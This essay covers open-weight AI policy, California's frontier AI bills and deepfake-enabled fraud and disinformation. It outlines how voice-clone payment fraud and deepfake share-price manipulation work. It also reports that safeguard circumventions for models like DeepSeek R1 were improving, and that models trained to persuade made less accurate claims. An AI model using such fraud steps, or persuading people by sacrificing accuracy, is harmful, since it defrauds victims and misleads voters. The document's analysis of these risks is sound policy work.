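The gap between open and closed models has narrowed. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. Özcan and colleagues, who cite that estimate, wrote in July 2025 that open-weight models were catching up within a few months, although Meta's Llama 4 had fallen short of expectations. According to CEPA's *AI Confusion*, Kimi K3 is nearly as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and costs half as much. This fits Bateman's 2022 expectation that any lead in AI software would be short-lived because the software is easy to copy.

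When open models are only slightly behind closed ones, a company can delay the spread of a dangerous skill by keeping its model closed, but it can't prevent it. People will probably be able to download a comparable model within months, though defenders can use that time to fix software or prepare in other ways. The short gap also means that existing open models improve quickly, so each new release adds less risk. Bateman and colleagues raised this possibility in 2024.

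The decision is also no longer mainly up to Americans. The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in Kimi K3 or in recent models from DeepSeek and another developer. According to KrASIA's *Why Open-Weight AI Is the New Frontier in the US-China Tech Race*, the Trump administration has floated a ban on Chinese open-weight models over the objections of American technology companies. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reports that security officials were alarmed by Kimi K3's combination of strong coding, low cost and few guardrails.

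Schnapper-Casteras, of the Atlantic Council, argues for enforcing existing laws and setting clear security standards instead of a ban. Fedasiuk is concerned about American businesses depending on developers that Chinese law can compel to assist state intelligence. A ban could prevent that dependence, but it would do little about criminals, who can keep using copies they already have.

The US government has also introduced a voluntary arrangement in which developers give authorities access to frontier models 30 days before release, according to CEPA. The Bellagio group recommended this kind of structured access, but Chinese developers have little reason to take part.

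Cheap, capable open models may also help criminals. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. But they cited tests showing that ways around the safeguards of models such as DeepSeek's R1 were improving quickly. They also cited early cases in which misuse began almost as soon as a model came out.

Open models may therefore be making ordinary attacks easier to carry out in large numbers. That possibility doesn't overturn the reassuring 2024 finding, because it doesn't show that a major company should have kept a particular model closed. But the finding covered much weaker models than Kimi K3.

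### California's two bills

While the Bellagio group was looking for common ground, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a computing threshold adapted from Biden's order. It also covered versions that someone had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass-casualty events or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would also have had to publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut their models down. The state attorney general could have sued violators.

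The shutdown duty was a particular problem for open models because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Legislators amended the bill to limit the duty to models under the developer's control. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford still feared that it would discourage people from building on open models. The amendment addressed much of this concern, but developers would also have had to guard against "unsafe post-training modifications", which is much harder once anyone can download the weights. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who supported the bill, thought the danger of irreversible harm justified more than a line in the terms of service.

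Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic gave it measured support. All three had staff among the Bellagio signatories, so the consensus hadn't settled what the law should require.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed with its goals but objected to "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, as Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* quotes him. He also warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

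Bateman does not appear to have published a position on SB 1047, but two of his Carnegie colleagues, Kohler and Klaus (2024), did in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. They argued that the state should require basic transparency and diligence and otherwise leave companies room to experiment. They also pointed out that negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care, so the bill would mostly have clarified an existing duty.

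The joint paper partly supports the design of SB 1047. The bill used both cost and computation as measures instead of just one, but both track a model's size, and the signatories had warned that numerical thresholds can mislead. The bill's division of responsibility was closer to what they had in mind, since companies would write their own plans, auditors would check them and the state would enforce the law. The bill also protected whistleblowers.

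After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, which published its recommendations the following June in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Carnegie president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the AI auditing researcher Deborah Raji, who had both signed the Bellagio paper, co-wrote the report. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, sought to put the recommendations into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)*, called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

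Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a framework every year explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* Large developers must also regularly send the results of their risk assessments to the state. All frontier developers must publish a report before deploying a new frontier model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

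Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call such measures "evidence-generating". These measures address the lack of good information that troubled the Bellagio group, but leave the release decision with the company.

### Bateman's own remarks on AI regulation

Bateman also co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on putting frontier AI policy into practice in California and elsewhere, with Scott Singer, Michael Chen and others. Speaking for himself in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, his first episode as host of *The World Unpacked*, he discussed a worldwide freeze on the most advanced AI research with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Bateman and Soares, 2025). Soares believes that AI much smarter than humans would kill everyone and that governments should agree to stop its development.

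Bateman took the danger of mass destruction from AI seriously and told listeners that fear of it was "not a fringe view within the field". He was more doubtful about a freeze, and asked whether it would leave the United States permanently ahead, China a little behind and everyone else at the bottom, and what those countries would get in return. He recalled that international talks he had taken part in, such as those on norms for cyber operations, very often got stuck on monitoring and enforcement.

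Bateman's questions are not a policy proposal, and he ended by telling Soares, "I hope you are wrong." But the enforcement problem he raised is especially hard for open weights. Inspectors might find a data center full of chips, but they would have little chance of finding every downloaded copy of a model.

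## AI-made deception and what works against it

Four years before the Bellagio meeting, Bateman was already studying cheap, convincing fakes, one of the harms people fear from widely available AI. Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text made or altered by AI. Deepfakes are lifelike, deceptive synthetic media, usually a video or recording of a person saying or doing something that never happened. Disinformation is a claim that the speaker knows to be false, whether or not AI helped make it. A film studio that clones an actor's voice with permission is producing synthetic media but not disinformation. Someone who posts an old photo of a queue outside a bank and says it is from this morning is spreading disinformation without using AI.

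### Ten scenarios for financial harm

Bateman (2020), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, described ten ways to do financial harm with synthetic media. Few real cases existed, so he started from crimes that were already common and asked how much more effective AI would make them. This approach is close to the idea of marginal risk in the later paper on open models. In February 2020, the Carnegie Endowment had brought together more than 30 experts to discuss the problem. Some ranked deepfakes among the most serious technology threats to finance, while others thought they were overhyped.

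Three of the scenarios target individuals: identity theft with a cloned voice, calls from a fake relative or official who demands money, and blackmail with synthetic pornography. In the four that target companies, a criminal could trick an employee into making a payment, move a share price with an invented event, move it with a crowd of fake customers, or start a run on a bank. One targets whole markets with a fake event that sets off a sudden crash.

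The remaining two target central banks and regulators. Someone could "leak" a fake recording of officials discussing interest rates, or flood a public consultation with machine-written comments. A Harvard student had already shown in 2019 that the second idea works, by generating and submitting 1,001 comments on a real proposed rule for less than $100. Reviewers couldn't tell them from genuine ones. The fake comments made up more than half of all the comments the agency had received until the student withdrew them.

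Bateman calls a fake "narrowcast" if it goes privately to a chosen victim, for instance by phone, and "broadcast" if it is meant for the public. Journalists and social media companies can find and debunk a public video, but hardly anyone monitors phone calls. He thought policymakers, who were mostly worried about elections, had neglected narrowcast fakes.

### How the schemes work

To commit payment fraud with a cloned voice, a criminal picks a company and an executive its staff will obey, and collects recordings of the executive from online videos or a voicemail greeting. In 2020 one seller of voice software said five minutes of speech was enough for a convincing clone. The criminal trains the software on the recordings, calls an employee from a number that looks genuine, and types the words for the cloned voice to speak. The caller says the matter is urgent, which discourages checking,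 and the employee blames any odd sounds on a bad line.

In 2019 criminals apparently used this method to pose as a German chief executive and got $243,000 from a British subordinate, who recognized the boss's slight accent and "the melody of his voice". Bateman thought a more ambitious scheme could use live video. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

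In the stock market version, the criminal borrows shares in a company and sells them, planning to buy them back at a lower price. The criminal then clones the chief executive's face and voice from interviews and earnings calls, and releases a video in which the executive appears to admit in private that the company is insolvent. The executive denies it but can't easily prove that a private conversation never took place, so whether people believe the denial depends on the executive's reputation. If the criminal sold 10,000 shares at $20 and buys them back at $17, the profit is $30,000, even if the truth comes out an hour later.

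Small companies are easier targets because their share prices move more readily and they have fewer resources to defend themselves. Bateman thought any organization already in a scandal was especially vulnerable, since people are more likely to believe a fake that fits what they have already heard.

He concluded that these schemes could seriously hurt people and firms but did not threaten the stability of the global financial system or of healthy national markets. False news had rarely moved whole markets, and then only briefly. In 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost $136 billion in three minutes and regained it in the next three. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, caused the index to dip by about 0.3 percent, and it soon recovered. Bateman was more worried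 about emerging economies and countries already in a financial crisis, where people may not trust the officials who deny a rumor.

### What the losses look like now

A month after the paper came out, Bateman (2020) wrote that deepfakes were "far from the biggest" threat of financial deception, though a growing one. Official figures for 2025 support both points. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), Americans filed 22,364 complaints related to AI, about 2 percent of all internet crime complaints. They reported losses of $893 million in those complaints, about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion total.

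The AI figure is rough. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks it may be too low. A victim who was completely fooled by a cloned voice might never mention AI. Other complaints may mention AI only because, for instance, the scammer was selling a fake AI investment. But even if the true losses were ten times higher, they would be tiny next to the US economy, so Bateman's conclusion about financial stability still seems sound.

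His scenarios were a less reliable guide to how people would lose money. About $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which are not among the ten. Typically, the scammer makes contact through social media or a dating app, moves the conversation to a private chat and persuades the victim to send cryptocurrency to a fake trading site that displays invented profits. Scammers use AI to make fake profiles, identity documents and videos of public figures, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The same scheme can use a broadcast fake first and a narrowcast one later.

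Two of the crimes Bateman analyzed have grown more slowly than internet crime as a whole. Losses from business email compromise, the category that includes fake payment requests from a boss, rose from $1.7 billion in 2019 to $3.0 billion in 2025, but their share of all reported losses fell from nearly half to about 15 percent. Extortion losses rose only from $107 million to $122 million, less than inflation. Money is a poor measure of the harm from extortion, though. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sexual extortion in 2025, over 11,000 of them from people under 20, who lost little money but may have suffered badly in other ways. Imposter scams, another of his scenarios, have grown much faster than either crime. The Federal Trade Commission counted $667 million in losses to imposter scams of every kind in 2019. In 2025, Americans reported losing $2.9 billion to fake officials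 and fake technical support alone.

Bateman expected most criminals to keep using "cheapfakes", deceptive media made without AI, because deepfakes took more skill and effort. Deepfakes now require less of both. In 2020 a person had to plan each call and type the words, and he called automating this "a complex and novel undertaking". AI voice systems can now hold a conversation on their own. Bateman also thought some victims would be suspicious of a call from a governor or senator. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages, often to contact other officials, who would find such a message less strange.

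### Rating the defenses against disinformation

Fraud is illegal almost everywhere, but governments in democracies can't simply ban false political claims. In *Countering Disinformation Effectively*, Bateman and Jackson (2024) reviewed hundreds of studies to find out which remedies work. Dean Jackson, a specialist in democracy and media, had worked for the congressional committee on the January 6 attack. Bateman and Jackson use the word "disinformation" reluctantly, because people often apply it to any view they dislike, and because officials who declare what is true are claiming a kind of political authority.

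Bateman and Jackson rated ten interventions on how much researchers know about each, how effective it seems and how easily it scales. The ratings below are from *Key Takeaways From Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024).

| Intervention | How much is known | How effective | How easily it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting local journalism | Modest | Significant | Difficult |
| Media literacy education | Significant | Significant | Difficult |
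| Fact-checking | Significant | Modest | Modest |
| Labeling social media content | Modest | Modest | Easy |
| Counter-messaging | Modest | Modest | Difficult |
| Election and campaign cybersecurity | Modest | Modest | Modest |
| Sanctions, cyber operations and other statecraft | Modest | Limited | Modest |
| Removing networks of fake accounts | Limited | Modest | Modest |
| Reducing data collection and targeted ads | Modest | Limited | Difficult |
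| Changing recommendation algorithms | Limited | Significant | Modest |

No intervention gets the best rating in all three columns, but media literacy education comes closest. One successful method is "lateral reading", which means leaving a website to see what trusted sources say about it. At a public college in the northeastern United States, 12 percent of students did this before a course and more than half did afterward. A similar study in California found that the benefits lasted at least five weeks. But training can also make people too suspicious. Evaluations of programs in Ukraine and the United States found that trainees got better at spotting disinformation but no better at recognizing accurate news. Reaching a whole population through schools would also take years and cost a lot.

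Labels on social media posts are much easier to introduce, and their effect depends heavily on the wording. Large, blunt warnings can make people less likely to believe and share a false claim. Facebook put mild, neutral labels on COVID-19 posts in bulk, and its early research found no detectable effect on what users read or shared. Labels can also mislead, because some users assume any post without one has passed a check. During the 2020 election, the Donald Trump tweets that Twitter labeled as disputed spread further than his unlabeled ones, though this may be because Twitter labeled the tweets that were going to spread most anyway.

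Local journalism is the most expensive remedy and the one with the least direct evidence. One estimate put the cost of covering every US community properly at $52 billion a year. About a quarter of the American newspapers that existed in 2004 had closed by the end of 2020. Communities that lost a paper became more polarized, and a study covering 1869 to 2004 found that civic participation rose when a town got its first one. Bateman and Jackson acknowledge that nobody has tested whether paying for new reporters reduces disinformation, so their "significant" rating for effectiveness is partly a forecast, as is their effectiveness rating for recommendation algorithms.

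Even a well-studied remedy like fact-checking can fall short. Bateman and Jackson reviewed nearly 200 articles on it and found that it often corrects a specific false belief but has little effect on whom people vote for. Its scale also depends partly on what companies are willing to do. In January 2025, Meta announced that it was ending its fact-checking program in the United States, which had supplied many of the labels on Facebook and Instagram.

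Because so much is uncertain, Bateman and Jackson recommend that governments behave like investors. They should fund a mixture of quick measures, such as fact-checks and labels, and slower ones, such as education and journalism, then shift money as evidence comes in. This advice is sensible but limited. Investors can see their returns, whereas researchers, by Bateman and Jackson's own account, can't yet measure how much harm disinformation does, which makes it hard to know when to shift money. Bateman and Jackson also don't say how much of the money each measure should get.

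### AI, elections and persuasion

Bateman's comments on AI in elections have been fairly calm. In July 2020 he wrote that political deepfakes might be harder to fight than financial ones, because the law protects political speech and courts rarely overturn an election. In January 2024, at the start of a year of major elections, he and Jackson wrote that deepfakes had so far had "hardly any political impact". They pointed to fake videos of Presidents Zelensky and Putin that hackers got onto television during the war in Ukraine. Neither seemed to persuade many people, perhaps because viewers trusted the authorities who debunked them.

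Bateman and Jackson also gave psychological reasons for doubt. Repetition, group loyalty and a good story often influence belief more than how realistic a fake looks. Advertisers had spent years tailoring messages to individuals with unimpressive results, so AI-written personal messages might disappoint too. AI could also help counter deception, for example by finding evidence for fact-checkers. Bateman and Jackson wrote that it was "too soon to make strong predictions".

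The 2024 elections mostly went as they had suggested. That January, New Hampshire voters received calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the primary, which Biden won anyway as a write-in candidate. In December the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a review of 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

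Experiments with chatbots are less reassuring. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The conversations took place about two months before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier researchers had measured for campaign ads. The pro-Trump version moved likely Harris voters by about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points.

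Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a larger study, published in *Science* the same month, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 AI models. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference, as Bateman and Jackson would have expected. Training a model specifically to persuade had a much larger effect. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, but they were also less accurate.

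Bateman and Jackson had written that lifelong commitments "are not easily dislodged". Yet in a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This suggests that AI can weaken stubborn beliefs and could be useful against disinformation.

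An obvious objection to the calm view is that an election held in 2024 provides little evidence about the far stronger models of 2026. Bateman and Jackson can reply that their case never depended on the technology being weak. If realism isn't what makes people believe a lie, a more realistic fake won't change much. That reply is fairly convincing for deepfake videos but weaker for chatbots, which persuade through argument and can answer each doubt.

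A better reply is that the volunteers in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and paid attention to it, while a real campaign has to compete for voters' attention. But this difference matters less as more people choose to ask chatbots about politics. Those conversations are private, like the narrowcast fakes that worried Bateman in 2020, so a count of public deepfakes would miss them.
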